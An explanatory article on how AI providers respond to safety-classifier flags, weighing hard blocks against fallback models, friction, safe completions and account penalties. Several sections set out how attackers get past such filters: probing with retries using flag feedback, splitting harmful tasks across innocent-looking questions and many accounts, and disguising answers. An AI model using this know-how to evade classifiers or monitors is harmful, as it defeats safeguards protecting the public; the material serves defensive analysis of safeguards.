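# Graduated responses to safety-classifier flags instead of hard blocking

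## What happens after a classifier flags a request

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the main model, that checks whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted area. Companies that offer large language models to the public run classifiers on topics where they fear serious harm, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. When a classifier finds a match, it raises a flag, and the company then has to decide how to handle the request. The simplest choice is a hard block, which means refusing the request outright and offering nothing in its place. A graduated response is anything between a hard block and an ordinary answer, or any response scaled to how suspicious the request looks and how much harm it could do.

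Harmful requests are rare, so most flagged requests come from people who meant no harm. This is the main reason for the interest in graduated responses.

### What the classifier reads

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. At every token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. The system can therefore block a request before the model writes anything or stop an answer partway through. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, trained both classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For instance, the list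 permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

Classifiers that read the prompt and the answer separately missed some jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should have withheld. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that testers got through by scattering a request across harmless-looking text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only beside the question. A classifier that reads the answer together with its prompt roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks.

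Classifiers also check material the user didn't type. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for two of the company's 2026 models, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the assistant's memory. That might explain one complaint about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with unusually broad safeguards. The news site Silicon Canals reported that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, was getting flags in new coding sessions whose only input was the word "Hello". The tool may have already loaded files about epidemics, but this is a guess.

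### How a flag differs from a model's own refusal

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests without a classifier, in which case the model writes the refusal itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this training, the classifiers that act during a conversation, and later analysis of misuse as separate layers of defense. A program that uses the models can easily mistake a trained refusal for a classifier's block, because both are returned with the label "refusal". According to a billing guide from Anthropic, developers should check a separate field to see which classifier fired.

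Most of the protection against jailbreaks seems to come from the classifier. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, the model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. A company can also retrain a classifier without changing the model. After Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic had a new classifier ready by the end of the same month. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

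A classifier outputs a score or a category, and the company can program its software to respond to that output however it likes. This matters for graduated responses because a model's refusal is already the answer, which leaves the company nothing to decide.

### Two decisions, often run together

Whether to flag a request and what to do about the flag are separate decisions. Cunningham and colleagues define "flag rate" as the proportion of queries refused, but their own system depends on keeping the two decisions apart. Its first stage is a linear probe, a tiny classifier that adds almost no computation because it uses numbers the main model already produces as it writes. In a month-long shadow trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system made decisions without enforcing them, the probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic. That was too much to refuse outright, so the system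 passed the flagged exchanges to a larger, more accurate classifier. The final refusal rate was 0.05%, or one refusal for about every 110 first-stage flags. The designers could set the probe's threshold low because its flags only sent exchanges to the second classifier.

The same logic should apply to the responses users see. With milder responses, a company can tolerate more false alarms and so catch more harmful requests before honest users object.

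On Claude Opus 5.5, the response to a flag varies with the topic and the user's settings, but not with whether the flag was correct. After a cybersecurity flag, an older model may take over the request, while an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning is blocked outright. A user who has switched off the automatic handover gets a pause and a chance to edit the message. Developers who reach the model through their own programs get a hard block unless they have set up an alternative. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows this block as a response that has no content but includes a category such as "cyber" and one sentence of explanation.

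### Dual use and false positives

A false positive is a flag on a harmless request. Some are simple mistakes, but many come from dual use, where the same knowledge or help serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

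Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four bands: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as debugging. Penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, falls in the high-risk dual-use band. Whether it is legitimate depends on who does it and under what authorization, and the text of a request seldom proves either.

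Better training data helps only up to a point. *Constitutional* rules can describe the harmless uses of a topic as well as the harmful ones, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open-weight classifier, does this for contexts such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis. But an honest request and a dangerous one are sometimes identical. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. Anthropic investigated but could not tell whether the purpose was benign. It closed the accounts involved because the users had also hidden where they were and what they were doing.

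Companies flag some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic gives its classifiers a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary then yields only material from the margin, which is probably harmless. Fable 5's margin was so wide at launch that its classifiers flagged almost all biology queries. An update in August 2026 cut biology flags by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing.

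Anthropic describes a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. Professional virology is inside that scope, so a flag on a virologist's harmless question counts as correct. It would be a false positive under the plainer definition, which covers any flag on a harmless request. A company that uses the scope-based definition can therefore report a low false-positive rate even if a whole profession finds the model useless for its work.

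### Why most flags are wrong

In a hypothetical case, a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Requests | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 5,095 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 flags, or about 2%, are correct. The share is this low because there are so many harmless requests, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one in 200 of them.

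Catching more of the harmful requests barely raises the share of flags that are correct. A classifier that caught all 100 would still be right in only about 2% of its flags. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth, 0.05%, helps much more, leaving about 500 false flags and raising the share of correct ones to 16%. Flags would also be more reliable if harmful requests were common. With 10,000 in the million, about two in three of the original classifier's flags would be correct.

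Security engineers faced this problem long before language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day and has two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, the two real ones would make up about 2% of the total, and Axelsson expected staff to have stopped paying attention by then. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare the event is.

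Better models still have this difficulty. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested language models as monitors that predict harmful conduct, and assumed that 8% of cases were harmful, which is 800 times the rate in the invented example. None of the models met the benchmark's standard for an informative monitor, which was to catch at least 75% of the harmful cases and be right in at least 70% of its flags.

The invented classifier's 0.5% rate is too pessimistic for the best narrow systems. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05%, which would mean 500 refusals in a million requests. If only 100 of the million were harmful and the classifier caught them all, the other 400 refusals, or four in five, would still fall on honest users. The true number of harmful requests could be higher or lower than 100, which would change that share.

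A company still shouldn't ignore its flags. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every alarm is costly because so many are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposed a policy for responding to alarms that included waiting, which was effectively an early graduated response.

### What a hard block costs an honest user

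The first loss from a flag is the help the user asked for, and some users lose it more often than others. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger the safeguards that switch models. That figure is an average across all users, and a biologist could expect a flag on nearly every request when the classifier was flagging almost all biology. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger a flag. Fable 5 passed such requests to a weaker model, whereas a hard block would have left him with no answer.

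The user also loses time guessing which phrase or file set off the classifier, changing it and trying again. In 2025, Anthropic warned developers in its documentation that a conversation would keep producing refusals until they removed or rewrote the refused turn.

A block is a nuisance to someone chatting, but it can ruin an automated task that is already many steps in. When a classifier blocks a request to Anthropic's models, the response is empty but carries the code that normally means success. A program that checks for errors but not refusals will therefore continue with an empty result. If the classifier fires partway through an answer, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer.

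Finally, a block can feel like an accusation. In a sample message in its documentation, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells the user that the request "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content". In the invented example, 98% of the requests blocked with such a message would have been harmless.

### The available responses

The main alternatives differ in when they act and in whether the user learns of them.

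| Response | What happens | When it acts | Is the user told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified access | The company lightens the safeguards for users who have shown who they are and why they need the help. | Before the answer | Yes |
| Friction | The user meets a warning, a wait, an extra check or a charge, but no refusal. | Usually before | Yes |
| Safe completion | The model helps as far as policy allows and leaves out operational detail. | During | Often, though the answer may not mention the gap |
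| Fallback | Another model, usually a less capable one, answers instead. | During | Depends on the company |
| Silent degradation | The company makes the answer worse and does not say so. | During | No |
| Human review | A person examines the flagged request or the user's appeal. | Before or after | Varies |
| Delayed enforcement | The company lets the answer through, records it, and acts later on the request or the account. | After | Later, if at all |

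The last column matters to attackers as well as to honest users, because a visible response helps anyone who probes the filter by sending many requests to learn where its boundary lies. But hiding a safeguard can draw criticism. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* objected at launch that Anthropic had announced some of the model's safeguards and hidden the rest from users. The hidden safeguard covered requests about building advanced AI, and Anthropic made it visible within days.

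The tone of a reply does not always show whether it is a hard block or a graduated response. Suppose a user asks about drug doses and gets a kind, apologetic message with a helpline number. If the message gives nothing the user asked for, it is still a hard block, even though the helpline may be worth offering and may matter more to some users than the answer would have. The same message would be an ordinary answer if the user had asked where to find support. A reply that withheld the doses but explained which drugs are dangerous together would be a graduated response if the user had also asked about that.

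## What an attacker learns by testing a filter

Someone trying to get past a filter can change their request slightly each time and see which versions get through. How well this works depends partly on how the company responds when the filter flags a request.

Three properties of the response matter: what the sender can learn from it about whether the classifier raised a flag, how much useful help it gives beyond what the sender could have got from other tools, and what each attempt requires in money, time, accounts and exposure.

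With a hard block, an attacker learns clearly from each attempt whether that wording worked. A refusal gives them no usable answer, but they lose only the price of the request unless somebody is counting the flags. If nobody is, they can try again at once, and repeated refusals carry no added penalty.

Easy retries are a problem even for a very good classifier. If each attempt has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a system stops 95% of attempts, which is close to what Sharma and colleagues measured for theirs. At least one of 14 attempts would then succeed about half the time, and at least one of 60 about 95% of the time. The formula treats attempts as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, since a classifier that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones. But an attacker who can see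 which attempts failed can use that information to choose the next one.

### How much a yes or no is worth

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, measured how much attackers gain from seeing whether each request passes a monitor. They simulated attackers who could present the same request in several ways, each with its own chance of passing. In the typical setting, an attacker who used only one way succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one who knew all the chances in advance succeeded 99.8% of the time. An attacker who started without this knowledge, and learned only from whether each request passed, succeeded 99.4% of the time.

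In that simulation, feedback helped the attacker almost as much as inside knowledge of the monitor. The monitor stayed the same throughout, which favors the attacker. If a company retrained its classifier during the search, some of what the attacker had learned would be out of date.

The company learns much less from a block than the attacker does. The attacker knows that the request failed, but the company still doesn't know whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

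*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an automated search can defeat the strongest classifiers in commercial use by using feedback on whether each attempt was flagged, though the search triggers many flags.

A company could reveal less to attackers by hiding its response to a flag. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) argues that a slightly worse answer is harder for them to evaluate than a notice. But honest users also rely on knowing that a classifier fired, so they can rephrase the question, go elsewhere or report the mistake. A company that keeps its notices can instead make each flag carry stronger consequences for the user.

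### What a flag should cost

Research on fooling classifiers used to rate an attack by the total number of queries it needed. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this is the wrong measure for a security system, where a flagged query may cost the sender an account and an unflagged one costs almost nothing. They proposed this formula:

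cost of attack = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

Their experiments used image classifiers, including one that detects nudity, but the formula applies equally well to a language model.

They used the published rules of social networks to estimate how many flagged and unflagged queries an attacker could make. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, yet it let users put 1,000 photos in a single album. From such rules, they guessed that one account could make at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones. Attacks at the time didn't account for this difference, and at least half of their queries were flagged.

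Attackers can adapt once flags become expensive. Against a commercial image detector, an existing attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 drew flags. A version that the researchers redesigned to avoid flags needed 311 queries, but only 79 of them drew flags. If an attacker abandons each account after seven flags, the redesign cuts the number of accounts from 25 to 12. (An attacker willing to sit out Meta's one-day restriction would need fewer.)

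Another redesigned attack was less efficient. It cut flags by less than half and needed hundreds of times as many unflagged queries, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one flag is worth roughly 1,000 ordinary queries to the attacker. Even 79 flags are a lot if anyone is monitoring them. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research in this field, judged that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders.

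Counting flags can make it much more expensive to search for a wording that gets past a filter. In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs 2,000 flagged attempts to find one, at $0.02 each. If the company doesn't count flags, the search costs $40. If it closes an account after 20 flags and a new account costs $30, the attacker needs 100 accounts, which adds about $3,000 and raises the cost of each flagged attempt from $0.02 to about $1.52.

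| Case | Flagged attempts | Unflagged attempts | Accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody counts flags | 2,000 | 0 | 1 | $40 |
| Accounts close after 20 flags | 2,000 | 0 | 100 | about $3,000 |
| Accounts close after 5 flags | 2,000 | 0 | 400 | about $12,000 |
| Accounts close after 20 flags and the attacker searches more carefully | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | about $1,700 |

In the last row, the attacker halves the number of flags by making 10,000 extra attempts that raise no flags. Those attempts cost $200 and save about $1,500 on accounts, so the careful search saves about $1,300 overall.

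The example assumes that the company counts every flag, acts on exactly the twentieth, and cannot connect a new account with the closed ones. It also assumes that the classifier never changes and that what the attacker learns on one account holds on the next. Every account costs the same in the example, although buying so many might raise the price or attract notice. The example leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of getting caught. It also covers only the first person to find the technique. If that person publishes it, everyone else can use it with a few requests until the company fixes the classifier.

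Honest users can also reach the limit. At the 0.5% false positive rate used earlier, someone would collect 20 flags after about 4,000 harmless requests. A biologist using Fable 5 at its launch, when the classifiers flagged almost all biology, would have reached 20 flags after little more than 20 questions. Rephrasing after a mistaken flag also looks a lot like probing, so a company that penalizes retries will penalize some honest users because of its own errors.

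*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a novice attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Many people who fit that description could afford $3,000, so that cost may not deter them. The paper measures safeguards mainly by how long they take to get past. In its proposed test, a company pays people to get harmful requests past its safeguards and records how long they take. The company tells testers when it would have closed an account and adds a penalty to their time, but it leaves the account open. If it closed accounts, testers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would become erratic. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by finding ways around the identity checks on new accounts.

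If each replacement account took two hours to obtain, the 100 accounts in the invented example would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. That might deter a novice more than the money would. But Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical company, and the two-hour figure is invented, so neither is evidence of how long real attackers need.

### Looking for patterns across requests

Counting flags works only if the company can tell which requests belong together. It also misses attacks that raise hardly any flags.

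*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who split a harmful task into smaller questions that look innocent on their own. A classifier that read one prompt at a time could barely tell these from harmless questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.60, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack.

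The team then kept a record of each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30, and ran a classifier on them together. This raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but a smaller model's only from 0.76 to 0.79. They kept the most suspicious prompts, however old, because a record of recent prompts would soon fill up with harmless ones. Even so, false alarms rose significantly for every classifier when attackers mixed their questions with many harmless ones.

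This defense depends on the company being able to trace all of a user's requests to one person, which it couldn't do with the 100 accounts in the invented example. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor for attacks that use many accounts. As each request arrives, the monitor groups it with similar requests from other users, and a model checks whether the group looks like parts of one attack. This adds little delay for most users, though the slowest 1% of requests take longer.

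But similar requests may come from different people. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a program that would be harmful when complete. The accounts may belong to one attacker, who will put the parts together, or to three strangers with ordinary projects. Sun and colleagues prove that the company's records can be identical in both cases, and when they are, no analysis of the records can tell the two cases apart.

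Blocking some of these requests means blocking honest users too. If attackers get one attempt at each part and look just like honest users, no defense can push their success rate below 1 − *B*/*D*, where *B* is the number of harmless requests the company is willing to block and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In Sun and colleagues' data, *D* was 1,998 out of 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.5%. A company willing to block 1% of all the harmless requests, about 114, would still let at least 94% of attacks through.

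The company does much better if honest users return under accounts it recognizes and attackers use unfamiliar ones, because it can then be wary only of newcomers. In the most favorable version of the model, this stopped every attack while losing about 0.8% of the harmless requests. But the advantage depended on attackers having only one attempt. With the allowed loss fixed at 1%, attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts at each part and 92% of the time with sixteen.

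Real defenses did worse than the ideal one. The team tested them on 91 programming tasks and allowed each defense to refuse at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same code and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None stopped attackers within those limits. Even in a test that favored the defender, one retry raised the attackers' success rate against a simple text classifier from about 9% to about 99%.

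These numbers come from artificial tasks, and the team wrote the harmless requests to match them, so the numbers don't show how often real attacks would succeed. The proof also concerns help that honest users ask for. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to ask for working ransomware, so a company can refuse every such request with little harm to its users. For dual-use requests, though, the result is a strong argument for making retries harder. Sun and colleagues conclude that a company needs either a reliable way to link identities or a real burden on creating new identities and making repeated attempts. The possible means they list include payment, rate limits and credentials that preserve privacy.

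### What a successful attempt is worth

Making a filter harder to get past deters an attacker only if the answers aren't worth the effort. Clymer and colleagues suggest comparing the time someone would spend getting past the safeguards with the time the answers would save. If an unprotected model gives the same help, even an easy attack wastes effort.

Brown and colleagues call this payoff "misuse uplift" and define it as the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with the protected model, minus the share completed with a weaker model that refuses nothing. To measure it, they needed questions that protected models would refuse and weaker ones would get wrong. They started with 4,800 candidates and dropped those that capable models disagreed on and those that protected models would answer, which left 1,227. After they removed the questions that weaker models could answer correctly, 50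 remained in biology and some more in cybersecurity. Models that anyone could download were therefore able to answer much of what the protected models refused.

GPT-5 answered only about 1% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When attackers split the questions up using a small model, which on its own did little better than guessing, GPT-5 answered about 51% correctly.

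Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026, uses the same idea. The scale has four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
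| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The total score sets a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (Cyber Jailbreak Severity), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, however easy or widespread the technique is.

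Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets from a technique. The other two axes describe how much time and skill the next attacker will need, so they partly measure effort. Anthropic also lowers the capability gain rating if a technique produces a mix of good and bad results that only an expert could sort, because the attacker then has to supply the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

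A jailbreak can become less useful to attackers even if the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, this would have been a severe jailbreak. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak gives an attacker no new capability. A classifier that still blocks such help can therefore produce false positives without protecting anyone.

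The scale grew out of a dispute about how much an attacker gains. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

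Anthropic says the technique gave attackers nothing new. It reports finding the same flaws with several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It describes the behavior as routine defensive work inside the classifiers' safety margin.

Anthropic is judging its own product here. It ran the comparison, drafted the scale, and wanted its suspended model back on sale. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted in June that the company was still claiming that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, and was classifying this one as "narrow, non-universal". Anthropic says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong, but that assesses the safeguards as a whole, not what this technique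 could do. The comparison shows that weaker models could match the results in Amazon's report, but it does not show what the same technique might have got out of Fable 5 on harder targets.

Anthropic still closed the gap. Its retrained classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests, and the company did not say how many more when it announced the change. If Anthropic is right about what attackers gained from the technique, programmers now get more false positives so that Fable 5 will refuse something weaker models still do. The new classifier is easier to justify if the technique could have led to something worse, or if the government would not have lifted the controls without it.

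## Partial answers that leave out operational detail

A company that refuses a whole request often withholds information it would give anyone. For example, someone might ask how a poison affects the body and how to make it, and the answer to the first question is in any pharmacology textbook. A safe completion answers that question and leaves out the operational detail, such as the quantities, settings and troubleshooting that someone would need to carry out the task.

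OpenAI trains its models to give partial answers, so the behavior doesn't depend on a flag from a separate classifier. A company could also have its model give partial answers only when a classifier raises a flag. Most of the evidence concerns the trained version.

### What counts as a safe completion

A refusal with redirection declines the request and offers something else, such as safety advice or a helpline, while a safe completion answers part of the request itself. Unlike a deliberately bad answer, a safe completion is accurate and as useful as the policy permits. An answer from a weaker model is limited by what the model can do rather than by policy.

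It can be hard to tell a safe completion from a redirection. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which sets out OpenAI's method, gives the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks electrically from a distance. GPT-5 declined to supply figures, but pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets and offered to provide a circuit template with the numbers left blank. The paper presents this as a safe completion, but a user who wanted the figures would probably call it a polite refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who turn to language models for mental health support, counts safe completions as refusals when they steer the user to another topic.

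### How OpenAI trains it

OpenAI's earlier model o3 learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the prompt suggested about the user's intent. It answered the fireworks question in full when the wording was neutral but refused when the researchers made it sound slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. The newer method judges the answer instead of the prompt.

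In the first of two training stages, the researchers give a reasoning model a prompt and OpenAI's written policy on the topic, and the model picks one of three response modes.

| Response mode | When the model should use it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The request is harmless | A full answer |
| Safe completion | The policy restricts the content but does not ban it outright | High-level guidance without operational detail |
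| Refusal with redirection | Even a partial answer would be unsafe | A polite refusal, a short reason and some alternatives |

Another model checks the results against the policy and discards unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy text from the remaining prompts and train the new model on these examples, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and gradually shifts toward the kind that score well. The score, or reward, is

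*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a good alternative or a clear reason for refusing. With invented scores, three answers to the same dual-use question might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, unsafe answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
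| High-level answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Because the formula multiplies the two scores, an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero, however helpful it is. If the formula added them, the unsafe answer would get 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so the model would have little reason to prefer refusing.

The safety score can also fall between 0 and 1 for minor violations, so the formula can favor an answer with a minor violation if the extra detail is useful enough. For example, an answer with a bit too much detail might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. Its reward would be 0.63, slightly higher than the high-level answer's. How often this happens depends on how harshly the grader scores minor violations.

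OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit activity to suit the method. The old policy depended on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model now answers a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of well-known ones. Intent still matters in the clearest cases. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give someone else.

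### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI tested its own method, largely on its own users' prompts. Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymized ChatGPT traffic and collected four answers to each from every model. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, then rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 (something like a hard refusal) to 4 (a full answer).

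The researchers compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair had the same design, general training and amount of safety training, but one model learned to refuse and the other learned to give safe completions. The second pair was two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in design, training data and overall ability, so safe completion may explain only some of the difference between them.

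In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Among the malicious prompts, safety fell slightly on those about illicit activity, though the researchers think most of the extra failures were minor. Helpfulness rose by more than one point on malicious prompts but only a little on benign and dual-use prompts.

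This pattern is strange for a method that should benefit honest users. The scale partly explains it, because replacing "I can't help with that" with safety advice or a concrete alternative raises the score from 1 to 2 or 3. The grader also classified intent cautiously, labeling some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Some of the people who sent those prompts were probably honest, but the test can't measure how many.

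The team also used 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some harmless ones that looked dangerous. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe, and the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. In the confounded pair, the harm was moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages measure how severe the failures were, not how often they happened. The model trained on safe completions also gave milder unsafe answers in the controlled pair, which suggests that the training contributed to the drop in severity.

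Outside reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written each one.

| | Trained to refuse | Trained on safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: safety score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Controlled pair: share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: safety score | 0.85 | 0.90 |
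| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Yuan and colleagues treat the controlled pair as equal on safety, and the gap of 0.03 is too small to support much of a conclusion. The helpfulness result is the best evidence for the method, because only the safety training differed and the reviewers used their own judgment. But their experience was in general knowledge work, and a non-virologist may not notice when an answer leaves out what a virologist needs or includes something a virologist would find alarming.

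### When the general answer is the dangerous part

Independent researchers have found that high-level answers are less safe than they seem. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, scored highest on a combined measure that gives unsafe answers no credit for helpfulness, with 0.56 out of 1 against an average of 0.42.

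The team then sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave.

| Kind of answer | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |

High-level answers were rated no safer than direct ones. The models may have been vague about the riskiest prompts and answered the easier ones directly, so this doesn't show that vagueness makes an answer more dangerous. The grading was also rough, because the grader was a language model. On dual-use prompts, its harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single human's differed by 0.56. But even a generous correction for grading error would leave many unsafe answers that contained no instructions.

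Uppaal and colleagues suggest that a general answer can still reveal how something works, where it is weak or which strategy to choose. Models responded more safely when users asked for plans and procedures, where the danger is obvious, than when they asked for explanations or troubleshooting help.

Suppose someone asks which part of a city's water system would take longest to replace. An engineer ordering spare parts would need to know this, and so would a saboteur. The answer is the name of one part, so there are no steps to leave out. A safer response would explain how utilities rank their equipment by importance and replacement time. The engineer can apply that method to the utility's own records, which the saboteur probably doesn't have. A journalist investigating the city's preparedness wouldn't have those records either, so the safer response would help the journalist much less than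 the engineer.

OpenAI's policy covers such cases in principle, because providing ideas can count as helping with wrongdoing. The model still has to recognize the danger and then answer accordingly. To see which step had failed, Uppaal and colleagues went back to prompts that had drawn unsafe answers and asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models often chose an unrestricted answer, so they had missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had given unsafe detail when answering the prompts. A classifier that reads the answer might catch this second kind of failure, so a company that trains its models to give safe completions still has a use for one.

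### Turning a refusal into a partial answer

A company can get partial answers without retraining its model by changing the response at the time of the request. It can detect a problem answer and have a model rewrite it, but this takes extra computation and makes the user wait. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the answer while the model is writing it, but acknowledges that rewriting may give better results when the extra computation and delay are acceptable.

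The method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Adding a fixed pattern to these numbers can push the model toward a certain behavior. The team found a pattern for refusing by comparing activations on harmful prompts the model refused with those on harmful prompts it answered. They found a second pattern, for explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives, by comparing refusals that did this with curt ones.

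When a prompt arrives, the system checks whether the model's activations already lean toward refusing. If they do, it adds both patterns. The push toward refusing is strongest at the start and fades as the answer gets longer, while the push toward alternatives grows. The system doesn't use an outside classifier. A company with access to its model's activations could presumably use a classifier's flag as the trigger instead, but Kwon and colleagues didn't test that.

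On harmful prompts, the method raised the share of responses from Meta's Llama-3.1 that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. But the share of all alternatives that leaked unsafe content also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Since the model was also offering far more alternatives, leaking ones rose from about 2% of all responses to about 13%. A company might accept that increase on everyday topics in return for fewer curt refusals, but it would be a bad trade-off for biological weapons.

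The method also did little for a model that already gave constructive refusals. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 offered a safe alternative 84.3% of the time without it and 83.1% with it, and leaks rose slightly.

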